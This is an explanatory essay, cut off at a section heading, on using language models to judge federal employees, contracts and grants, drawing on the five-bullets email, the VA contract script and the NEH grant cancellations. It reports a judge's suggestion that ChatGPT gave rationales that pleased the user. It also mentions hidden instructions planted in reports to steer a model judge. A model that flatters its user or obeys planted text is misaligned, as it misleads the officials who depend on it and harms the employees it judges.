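# Language models as judges of public employees: can their verdicts on work and jobs be valid enough to support dismissal?

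## What it means for a language model to judge a public employee

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions. It can summarise a document or give a verdict on it, such as relevant or irrelevant, strong or weak, keep or cut. Governments have begun to run text about their contracts, grants and staff through these models and act on the answers. The stakes are highest when an answer could lead to someone losing a public job, because the law gives many public employees protections that most private employees lack. In the United States, an email brought the use of language models to judge public employees to wide attention.

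### The five-bullets email

On 22 February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, emailed the entire federal workforce, asking each person to list in about five bullet points what they had accomplished the previous week and to copy their manager. Elon Musk, who then led a cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had just posted on X that failure to respond would count as a resignation, but the email contained no such threat. Two days later OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell (2025), told agencies in *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* to review the replies, make allowance for people on leave or without email, and decide for themselves what to do about anyone who had not answered. Several agencies had already told their staff to ignore the request, and MPR News (2025) reported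 that about half the workforce did not reply. The request went out weekly until 5 August, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025).

Accounts differ on whether anyone meant a language model to judge the replies. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cited three unnamed sources who described a plan to feed the answers into a model that would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical", which they said was also why the email forbade links and attachments. Musk denied this in a post quoted in Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses*, "No LLM needed here", and described the exercise as a check that the employee "had a pulse". In July 2025 Scott Kupor, OPM's new director, said in FedScoop's interview *OPM’s Scott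 Kupor* that AI use had been "very light" and was probably mostly summarising. OPM had also forwarded replies to any agency that wanted them.

Kupor's account doesn't fit easily with Musk's denial, and it describes much less than NBC's sources did. It is weak evidence about the first weeks, because Kupor was not at OPM in February and he qualified the key sentence with "probably". His account also doesn't establish what the agencies did with the copies they received.

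OPM ended the exercise in August 2025. Kupor said managers already had other tools for knowing what their teams were doing (FedScoop, *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers*). The Defense Department had dropped the requirement for its civilians in May (CBS News, *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*). But Kupor (2025), in *Supporting Agencies Through Change*, left managers free to keep collecting the bullets themselves.

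The main official records published since then show no dismissal that rested on a model's reading of the replies. The inspector general's security audit comes closest to describing how the replies were processed. It found that one specialist's workstation ran scripts that sent the emails and analysed the responses, but it mentions neither a language model nor a dismissal. Internal emails that Bogardus (2025) obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for *How the Energy Department got DOGE'd* show officials and DOGE-linked aides exchanging lists and spreadsheets of staff, but no use of a model. In October 2026 a federal judge held that OPM had broken privacy law when it opened personnel records to DOGE, but the ruling was not about firings (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026).

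I would be wrong to read much into that silence, one might add on the government's critics' behalf, because the

 auditors worked under heavy constraints. OPM officials interrupted both demonstrations of the system, and OPM gave complete answers to only two of the auditors' eight information requests. On 8 August 2025 OPM's chief information officer shut the system down and wrote that he would authorise staff to dispose of its copies of the records. The claim that a model picked people to fire is therefore unproven, and some of the evidence that could settle it may be gone.

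WIRED separately reported in 2025 that DOGE staff had used Llama, one of Meta's downloadable language models, to classify replies to an earlier email. That email, the "Fork in the Road" offer of 28 January, invited more than 2 million employees to go on paid leave and resign later in the year. Classifying those replies is much easier than judging work, because each writer has stated a choice. An official who doubts the label can ask the writer, but nobody can check a verdict of "not mission-critical" that way.

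### What a model does when asked for a verdict

A language model writes a verdict on an employee the same way it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the instruction allows two answers, "critical" and "non-critical", and the model gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. Software that always takes the likelier answer will return "critical" every time, and the reader won't see how close the call was. Software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will return "non-critical" in about 38 runs out of 100, and two runs on the same text will agree only about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Many current models write out long working before they answer, and some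 can search files, so their verdicts also depend on that working and on any search results. But a model has information about what a particular payroll clerk's office does only if its training text covered it, someone supplied it, or the model could look it up.

Researchers call a language model that scores, ranks or classifies something "LLM-as-a-judge", or a model judge for short. For example, a model judge might grade five bullet points about a clerk's work from 1 to 5. Its prompt would contain an instruction, such as "Rate from 1 to 5 how essential this work is to the agency", followed by the bullet points. Small choices in the prompt matter because a job can be essential to the agency but not required by statute, or vice versa. Outsiders can argue about such choices only when they can see them, as they could after ProPublica obtained the prompts behind a review of Veterans Affairs contracts.

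Two further terms, reliability and validity, come from measurement theory, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to model judges. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated on the same case, and random error lowers it. If the clerk's report scores 4 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday with no word changed, reliability is poor. Validity is how far the evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score, and systematic error undermines it. A model judge that marks every report containing the word "training" as non-essential would be perfectly reliable, but it would be wrong about a person who trains air traffic controllers.

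The gap between the two occurs in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments, finds that high consistency across repeat runs often hides severe position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the prompt. An official who ran the same batch of reports twice in the same order could get the same list both times without detecting this bias.

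Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model is well calibrated at 90% confidence, about nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with that confidence are right. If only six in ten are, an official who treats "90%" as near certainty will treat many people unfairly.

### Three questions inside one verdict

A word such as "non-critical" next to an employee's name can express a judgment about at least three different things: how well the person performs their job, whether they broke a rule, and whether the agency needs that job done at all, whoever holds it. An employee's performance doesn't determine whether the job is necessary, so an excellent employee can hold a job that the agency no longer needs.

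These judgments also require different evidence. To judge performance, a manager needs a standard for the job and a record of work over time. To find misconduct, the manager needs a rule and proof that the employee broke it. Necessity depends on the agency's legal duties, its workload and who else could do the task. The employee's account of last week covers only a small part of that.

The five-bullets exercise mixed questions about performance, the job and conduct. OPM asked what the person had accomplished, which bears on performance. NBC's sources described a verdict on the job. Musk's threat applied to employees who did not reply, which is closer to a question of conduct. Kupor himself drew the distinction in his FedScoop interview, saying that staff who lose their jobs should be told whether the reason was a performance review, a decision that their function was unimportant, or a budget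 that could no longer cover everything.

Officials made this confusion without software in February 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) concerns the mass firing of probationary employees, mostly people new to their posts. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies a template letter telling each recipient that the agency had made its finding "based on your performance", but internally it told agencies to remove those they had not identified as mission-critical. The National Transportation Safety Board kept all 20 of its probationers after its chair explained, without citing anyone's performance, that they were critical to public safety and that most were assigned to recent disasters. Across the government, agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month, and the court found no mention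 in the record of a performance deficiency by anyone dismissed under the directive.

The court held the directive unlawful, in part because the stated reason had no rational connection to the facts. It did not order reinstatement, but it found that the false label was still harming people who had since moved on. That finding seems right, since telling the next employer "they closed my post" is very different from saying "they fired me for poor work." Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reported that the government has since asked an appeals court to reverse the decision. Whatever the outcome, the case shows how easily a judgement about jobs can turn into an accusation against the people who hold them.

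Some uses of AI to analyze staff writing don't help answer any of the three questions. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that DOGE had used AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment. Even if the AI detected that sentiment accurately, the results would not help an agency judge the quality of someone's work or the need for their job.

### Four uses of rising weight

The validity a model judge needs depends on how people use its output. The least demanding use is summarising, which Kupor described. A manager who gets a one-page summary of what a team of forty did last week can still read any of the forty replies. Errors in the summary are mostly omissions, and they become serious when the manager stops reading the replies.

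Sorting for attention goes a step further. The model puts each report in a pile, and staff look harder at some piles than at others. A flag, meaning a verdict that marks an employee or job for review or dismissal, does the employee some harm even if the review clears them. Missed problems tend to stay hidden because nobody rereads the pile that looked fine. The reported Llama exercise was a mild form of this sorting.

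A model that recommends proposes an outcome, such as "remove" or "retain", which the deciding official (the person with legal authority to dismiss) accepts or rejects. If the model decides, its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an official who has one afternoon to review a thousand recommendations will accept nearly all of them. NBC's sources did not make clear which they were describing, and OPM did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether humans would review the responses.

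In a private-sector lawsuit, plaintiffs allege the most consequential use of AI judgments, deciding who loses their job. They say that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, and that Meta used the scores to decide whom to lay off (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the claims. If the plaintiffs are right, the scores may have been an accurate count of output but an invalid measure of how well they worked.

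### The case for and against

One argument for using a model is scale. If a million people send five bullet points a week and a reader spends two minutes on each reply, reading them all takes more than 800 people working full time. No agency will pay for that, so without a model the replies would often go unread. A model can also apply one set of written criteria to everybody, whereas human supervisors differ in severity and may favor their friends. Heckman (2026), in *'A rushed and complicated system.'*, found federal managers "playing a numbers game" with ratings under a new limit on top scores. A model is also easier to test than a supervisor. An auditor can change the name on a report, run it again a thousand times and count how often the verdict changes.

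But a model applies its criteria to a text, which is a poor stand-in for the work. NBC Bay Area reported that in February 2025 managers at the Environmental Protection Agency sent their staff sample answers to the five-bullets email, so anyone who scored those replies would partly have been scoring the managers' drafting. Advocates of uniformity also tend to overlook how far an error can spread. A prejudiced supervisor harms one team, while a flaw in a prompt that every agency shares reaches every employee in the same week, and to the agencies it looks like consistency. An employee can ask a supervisor what she saw and challenge her memory of it, but can challenge a model's prompt, material and error rate only if the agency discloses them. Uniform criteria are fairer than favouritism only if they measure what the agency claims to be judging, and that has to be tested separately for each of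 the three questions.

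## Two federal programmes that screened contracts and grants with a model

Nothing public shows what prompt, if any, officials ran on the five-bullets replies. Two other programmes from early 2025 left much fuller records. One sorted contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and the other sorted grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research and public projects in fields such as history and literature. Neither judged staff, but both are relevant to judging staff because anyone can read the prompts and trace a verdict back to the question and the text that produced it.

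### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who worked for DOGE for nearly two months, wrote a script to find contracts that the VA could cancel or, in his word, "munch". ProPublica obtained the code, interviewed him and asked specialists in AI and in government purchasing to comment on the prompts.

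The script ran each contract through a language model twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then labelled the contract "munchable" or not and gave a reason. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, roughly 2,500 words, so it assessed long contracts from their opening pages. This puzzled the experts, because OpenAI's models accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

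The model's most obvious error, made in the first pass, was to value about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. It sometimes worked from an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked out an irrelevant number. Together, those entries come to more than $37 billion. Anyone who looked down the column would have suspected an error, because 1,100 separate contracts would not all have the same value. The department didn't need a language model for this task, since public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values. Lavingia said VA staff later fixed these figures.

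The second pass depended on poorly defined phrases. Lavingia told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". He explained in some detail what counted as direct patient care, but left the model to decide which medical equipment was "critical". He didn't define "core medical/benefits", and he had the model judge whether prices were reasonable without giving it any information about normal prices. Nearly every justification the model gave included some version of "direct patient care".

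That phrase explains why the model flagged contracts for the VA's internet service. Its stated reason was that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which is true, but a hospital can't run without it. The model applied the criterion sensibly, but the criterion was wrong, because directness is a poor guide to whether an organisation needs something. In another case the model's output described services as essential to accurate medical records and billing, but labelled the contract munchable because this was administrative support. The same wording would also count against payroll clerks and network engineers.

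The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could easily do. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that such a judgement takes a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staff availability. Lavingia conceded that the department couldn't hire people to take over the work because of a hiring freeze, which the contracts didn't mention.

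The worst case that ProPublica describes is a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to reposition patients, at VA medical centres including three sites in Maryland. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices. The model labelled every field for this contract "not found". It then classified the contract as munchable, citing the lack of evidence of essential medical procedures and "assuming" that the contract covered administrative or similar services. A person should have reviewed the empty record, but the model treated the missing information as a reason to cancel.

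Lavingia's revisions to the prompt probably made such false flags more likely. He recalled that one section most likely came from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Such corrections can lengthen the list of cancellations, but they don't remove contracts that were wrongly flagged.

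Lavingia said that "mistakes are always made" and blamed the faults on a shortage of time and proper tools. His main defence was that he knew others would vet the list before anyone made a final decision. The VA defended the exercise as "a commonsense precedent", and a senior official was already proposing to use AI to speed up decisions on the more than 2 million disability claims the department receives each year.

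Vetting can catch the model's mistakes. A reviewer who opened the ceiling-lift contract would have seen the error quickly, and a wrong label that somebody removes wastes only that person's time. But vetting works only if reviewers open the documents and know the work, and a 30-day deadline leaves little room for either. ProPublica's analysis gives examples and counts of stated reasons but no overall error rate, so it doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong. It does show that the prompt could not have separated necessary contracts from unnecessary ones with any consistency.

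### One question about 1,162 grants

NEH grants go through panels of outside experts, staff recommendations and a council of private citizens before the agency's chair approves them. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 of these grants in April 2025. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in Manhattan who heard the resulting lawsuits, drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

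NEH staff, following orders that President Trump had signed on taking office, first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March and received the ratings the next day. Neither man had previously worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox then used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked N/A.

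The American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for the groups that sued, contains the fullest text of Fox's prompt. Fox submitted the descriptions of 1,162 grants, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to answer factually in less than 120 characters, to start with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation, and not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". He did not define DEI, and when a lawyer asked what the model had understood by the term, he replied, "I don't know."

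The descriptions were short summaries from a spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked at the grant applications or project websites, though he thought the summaries were thorough. The order of the answer also matters. If a prompt puts "Yes." or "No." first, the explanation can't have informed the verdict unless the model works through the case beforehand.

Some of the results are hard to connect with DEI under any definition. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes", and its explanation only restated the topic and added the tag "#DEI". The answer ran to nearly 180 characters and began with "This description", both against Fox's instructions.

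A second project used specialised imaging to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the project would provide insight into Jewish thought. A third would have digitised flap books, which have movable paper parts, from a history of medicine library. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, later testified that this mischaracterised the grant.

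Other answers were arguably correct, but the question didn't match the presidential order. The American Historical Association's brief describes a "Yes" for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black citizens in Louisiana, and on what it meant for Black civil rights. The film does "relate at all" to DEI in a loose sense. But the order told agencies to identify grantees funded to "provide or advance" DEI programmes, and a history of a massacre doesn't obviously do that. Even perfect answers to Fox's question would therefore not have identified the grantees the order described. The law that created the NEH also directs it to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, so the prompt was bound to flag projects that Congress had asked the agency to fund.

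Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, each with a "Yes" and a "DEI Rationale". He and Cavanaugh then turned to roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Cavanaugh testified that they presumed these were wasteful too, unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. In the end DOGE cancelled 1,477 grants and kept about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

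A "No" from ChatGPT therefore saved almost no grants. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and the numbers support this. The model seems to have had little effect on which grants survived. It mainly supplied written reasons for cutting hundreds of grants that the agency's own staff had cleared.

### The official who objected

McDonald was the NEH's acting chair, and by law the chair awards its grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

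He still objected, based on the rationales themselves. On 1 April he emailed Fox that where a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He also conceded in the email, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. The day before that email, Fox had written to McDonald about "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that the pressure had not come from the White House and called it a "time pressure tactic".

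Fox sent most of the termination notices on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting. They came from an email account outside the NEH's official channels and carried McDonald's typed signature, which he had not entered himself. The notices contained standard paragraphs about the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, but did not explain why DOGE had picked each project. Recipients had never seen the label given to their project, so they could hardly contest it. Some had already rearranged their lives around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, alleges that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to do the work.

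The public knows about this prompt only because the grantees sued and a judge refused to accept the government's first set of documents. The government produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. McMahon ordered a proper search, which yielded about 3,700 more, along with depositions of Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald. In March 2026 the court allowed the scholarly groups to put videos of the DOGE depositions back online, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, lists the spreadsheets of staff ratings and DOGE reviews among the released material (ACLS, 2026).

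### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had withdrawn money from private speakers over the views it thought they expressed. They violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment. They were also *ultra vires* (beyond legal authority), because DOGE had made the decisions and Congress had given it no power over NEH grants. McDonald's name on the notices, which McMahon called "a fig leaf", didn't cure the lack of authority.

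According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the court ruled against the government on equal protection because it had used explicit classifications by traits such as race, sex and religion that served no legitimate government interest. The evidence included ChatGPT's rationales, one of which flagged an anthology because it "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust". When asked whether he had done anything to keep the model from discriminating by sex, Fox testified, "It didn't matter." The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind them.

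McMahon wrote that many of ChatGPT's rationales showed an "utter lack of reasoning", and suggested that the model might have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. The figures fit this conjecture imperfectly, because if ChatGPT left several hundred grants unflagged, it did not give Fox the answer he wanted every time. The words "at all" in the prompt are enough to explain many of the strange results.

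The ruling did not rest on any of this criticism. The judge wrote that some labels were plausible in a broad sense and others plainly weren't, but that in either case DOGE had acted on its perception that the grantee held a DEI-related view. A more accurate model would not have made the terminations lawful, and it might have made the First Amendment violation easier to prove by identifying the disfavoured viewpoint more precisely.

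The grantees also argued that cancelling grants en masse, without considering them individually, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act. This was the claim that would have tested the quality of the process, but McMahon left it undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had put her power to hear it in doubt and a win would have brought no further relief. The opinion contains facts that would help an employee argue that an agency may not rely on an untested model, but it does not rule on that point.

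The government appealed the ruling to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The Constitutional Accountability Center's undated *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the appeals court as still considering the equal protection question. In August the trial judge ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for the plaintiffs' possible legal fees, which she would decide only after the appeals ended.

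### Which faults a better model would fix

Both programmes judged contracts or grants from a short text, although fuller documents existed. Neither fully defined the term that decided the outcome, so what the model had learned in training helped to settle a question of policy. The VA prompt described "direct patient care" in some detail but left much of its meaning unspecified, and the NEH prompt did not define "DEI".

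Both programmes also corrected errors in only one direction. Lavingia's clarifications dealt with missed cancellations. Fox accepted as DEI the grants that staff had flagged and ran ChatGPT on those they had cleared, so the exercise could only add grants to the list. The NEH already had a rough check on the model, because every "Yes" for a grant marked N/A was a disagreement between ChatGPT and the people who ran the programme. Someone testing the model would have read the applications for a sample of these disagreements, but Fox treated them as DEI grants that staff had missed.

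The faults in the VA's screening were largely engineering problems: it cut contracts off at 10,000 characters, gave made-up contract values, and treated a blank record as grounds for cancellation. A newer model that read whole contracts, took prices from the official database and sent blank records to a person would avoid most of these faults. It would still need a workable definition of what the department can't do without. Deciding what the department can't do without is the part of the VA exercise closest to judging whether an agency needs a particular job.

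The NEH case differed in how people used the model's output, which a different model would not have changed. DOGE kept the source of the rationales from the acting chair, overruled him when he found them unconvincing, and cancelled most of the grants that the model had cleared.

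## What a short work report reveals about a job and the person doing it

A weekly work report is much shorter than the contract extracts that the model read at Veterans Affairs, and the person under judgement writes it. The five-bullets email also told staff to leave out classified information, as Ezell's memo shows. To get from five bullets to a verdict such as "poor performer" or "position not needed", an agency has to assume four things:

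1. The bullets describe the week truthfully and leave out nothing important.
2. The week was typical of the job.
3. The description shows how well the person did the work.
4. Nobody needs other records to judge the quality of the work or the need for the job.

If each of the four assumptions held for 80% of employees, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41%. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because it can't recover information that the writer didn't include.

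### Whether the report is true and complete

Most of the research on how accurately employees describe their work comes from job analysis, the surveys that employers use to find out what a job involves. *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 431 clerical staff at a large state organisation in the United States. Half saw statements worded as tasks, such as maintaining appointment calendars, and half saw the same statements worded as abilities. Both versions included fictitious items, including one about checking documents against standards that the organisation didn't have. On average, staff claimed one fictitious item when it was worded as a task and two when they were worded as abilities.

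Staff also claimed more of the genuine items when these were worded as abilities. The wording made almost no difference among 48 supervisors and trained analysts rating other people's jobs. Morgeson and colleagues therefore attribute the inflation to the wish to look good, which has a stronger effect when a claim is hard to check.

In a similar experiment, *Assessing the Validity of Job Ratings*, 177 state correctional officers filled in a 68-item list containing five tasks that nobody in their job performed. About 45% said they performed such tasks, and answering anonymously made no significant difference. That looks more like carelessness than lying. Ticking a box is also easier than inventing an event and sending the account to a manager who was there, so fabrication is probably rarer in weekly reports. An agency could find out by checking a random sample of reports against calendars and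 case logs. Until it does, specific claims such as "inspected four sites" deserve more trust than vague ones such as "ensured public safety".

Omissions are a bigger problem, and in 2025 some agencies required them. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff who chose to reply to keep "a high level of generality" and to assume that hostile foreign actors would read their answers, NBC Bay Area reported. Its research arm, the National Institutes of Health, later told staff to comply but stay general, according to NOTUS's *NIH Staff Are Asked to Comply*. According to FedScoop's *Agencies take cautious approaches to OPM email asking for list of accomplishments*, the Securities and Exchange Commission went furthest and made staff fill in a template from a spreadsheet of approved options. Two employees doing entirely different work could therefore send the same five lines.

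In March 2025, the Defense Department made weekly bullet-point reports mandatory for its civilian employees (Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs, *DoD releases guidance for DoD civilian employees*, 2025). An intelligence analyst who obeys the secrecy rules will write a vaguer report than a colleague in public relations, so a model that rewards detail will rate the analyst lower.

### Whether one week represents the job

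Even a complete and honest report covers only one week. Fisher (2008), in *What if we took within-person performance variability seriously?*, cites a study that followed 167 salespeople for 26 weeks. Only 27% of the variation in weekly sales came from lasting differences between people. The other 73% came from the same people having better and worse weeks. Factory workers were steadier, with correlations between one week's output and the next of 0.48 to 0.82. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rank people identically, and 0 means they are unrelated.)

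The sales figures allow a rough estimate of how many weeks an agency would need. If the weekly swings are random, the average of *k* weeks has a reliability of 0.27*k* / (1 + 0.27(*k* − 1)). One week gives 0.27, and it takes 11 weeks to reach 0.80 and 25 to reach 0.90. Sales are easy to count, whereas a free-text description would add errors of its own.

Collecting reports for several months would reduce the effect of random variation, but it would help little with important duties that rarely come up, such as running an evacuation. To show that a set of reports represents a job, an agency would have to compare the reports with the job's full list of duties and its workload over the year.

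### Which parts of performance a report can reach

Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, describe a consensus among personnel psychologists that job performance is what people do that contributes to the organisation's goals, excluding results that depend partly on other causes. OPM's email asked people what they had accomplished, which invites them to report results. A fraud investigator whose suspect confesses has a more impressive accomplishment to report that week than an equally good colleague whose suspect hires a lawyer.

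Psychologists divide job performance into several parts. Task performance is the core technical work. Contextual performance, also called organisational citizenship, covers helping colleagues, putting in extra effort and supporting the organisation. Counterproductive behaviour harms the organisation or the people in it, and includes theft, unexcused absence and bullying.

A self-written report is most informative about tasks, though it usually shows how much someone did rather than how well. "Processed 40 claims" doesn't show how many the clerk decided correctly. Writers mention helping colleagues only if they think it counts as an accomplishment, and people are unlikely to report their own bullying. A reader can't safely infer these missing parts from the tasks. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* cites pooled correlations of 0.74 between task performance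 and citizenship, which includes helping colleagues, but only 0.06 between task performance and counterproductive behaviour. A strong task record is therefore some evidence that a person is helpful, but almost no evidence that they behave well.

The writer also has to decide which work to mention, and that depends on how they see their own performance. The closest evidence on how accurate that view is comes from research on self-ratings. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings*, pooled 115 samples with 37,752 people and found a correlation of 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after statistical correction. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone in the bottom half by their own rating has a 57% chance of being in the supervisor's bottom half, compared with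 50% if the ratings were unrelated. In Western samples, employees also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did.

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier results. The average correlation between self-assessment and performance was 0.29, and the six meta-analyses on vocational skills found correlations from 0.19 to 0.36. People judged themselves more accurately on specific abilities than on broad ones, and more accurately on simple or familiar tasks, but many public jobs are complex and hard to score.

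Some of this disagreement comes from the supervisors themselves. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only 0.52 on average, according to *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*. Objective output makes a fairer comparison. In *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Managerial Ratings and Self-Evaluations*, Jaramillo, Carrillat and Locander (2005) found that salespeople's objective results had a corrected correlation of 0.44 with managers' ratings and 0.34 with self-reports. The gap is not large, and other researchers dispute that managers are the better judges.

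Employees know things about their work that supervisors don't. In *Blind Spots in Assessing and Predicting Key Dimensions of Job Performance*, Schroder, Ingold and colleagues (2025) found only modest agreement between employees and supervisors on every part of performance they examined, and they argue that both perspectives can add information. This supports asking employees for their account, but not relying on it alone. An agency that wanted to score the accounts would have to show that the scores correlate with an independent measure, such as audited error rates for the same staff.

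### Guessing quality from a summary

The closest tests of whether a model can judge work from its author's own summary come from universities. The abstract of a research article resembles a work report because it is brief and the people who did the work wrote it to make a good impression. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's former Information School. The school had reviewed them to decide what to enter in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. Two colleagues had read each article and a senior team had agreed a rating, which the study converted to a scale from 1 to 4. The school didn't use these ratings for promotion or appraisal.

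The researchers removed author and journal names from the full texts. In March 2025 they gave the articles to ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with instructions adapted from the REF's criteria of originality, significance and rigour. Each model scored each article 30 times in each of several formats, from the title and abstract alone to the full text, and the researchers averaged the 30 scores.

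The models tended to give higher scores to articles that the department rated higher, with moderate correlations for ChatGPT and weaker ones for Gemini. Supplying the full article made no clear difference, although 58 articles are too few to detect a small one. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the score rather than evaluating the research, because the models did about as well without seeing most of the article.

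The models were especially poor at recognising weak work. With the full text, ChatGPT-4o gave average scores of 3.03 to 3.17 to the three articles the department had put in its lowest category. One article from the top category also averaged 3.17. Gemini barely distinguished between the articles when it read them as PDFs, giving a 3 in 95.2% of 1,740 runs. An agency that used such a model and dismissed only people with low absolute scores would dismiss hardly anyone. If it dismissed the lowest-scoring tenth instead, the dismissals would depend on tiny differences in score.

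When ChatGPT had only an article's abstract, its written reviews also sometimes criticised the article for lacking details that were in the full text, such as how the authors coded their data. The VA's model similarly treated the blank record for the ceiling-lift contract as a reason to cancel it. A model that made the same mistake with a work report would assume that the employee hadn't done whatever the bullets left out.

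"Guess" may be slightly too harsh a word. An abstract contains information about a study, and the researchers suggest that it may summarise value that peer reviewers have already checked. But five bullet points about last week's work have had no such check. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may make better use of a full article. Even so, *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that full texts generally raise the scores models give, while other research has not found that they make the scores more accurate. The paper suggests that models may treat long accounts of complex methods as a sign of quality, whether or not the methods are good.

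Results for a different kind of document look much better. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o mini on the statements that university departments write for the REF about their own research environments. The model's scores had correlations above 0.6 with expert scores in 27 of 34 subject areas. It may help that the statements contain figures as well as narrative. But the experts were scoring the same statements, so the agreement shows that the model and the experts read them in similar ways, not that the statements were accurate.

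### Reports written to please the reader

Staff who know that a model will score their reports have a reason to word them to score well. *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation* (2025) warns that researchers might craft their abstracts to get high scores. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,245 articles and found that abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt" scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale. The wording may have raised the scores, or the research may have been more original.

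Experiments that change only the wording rule out that explanation. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which researchers repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using the models' review scores as feedback. Ratings from three models rose, although the rest of each paper stayed the same. An employee could similarly ask a chatbot to make five bullets sound more essential.

Using AI to draft a report isn't necessarily dishonest. It can help a good technician who writes badly, removing a difference that should never have counted. It can also add claims that the writer doesn't check, which may make staff who write their own plain sentences look worse. Managers can have the same effect by sending round sample answers, as those at the Environmental Protection Agency did. Some writers may also plant text to steer the model, such as a hidden instruction to give a high rating.

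Tying dismissal to the score increases the incentive, which an agency could reduce by using the reports only to start a conversation between employee and manager.

### Why a report can't show whether a job is necessary

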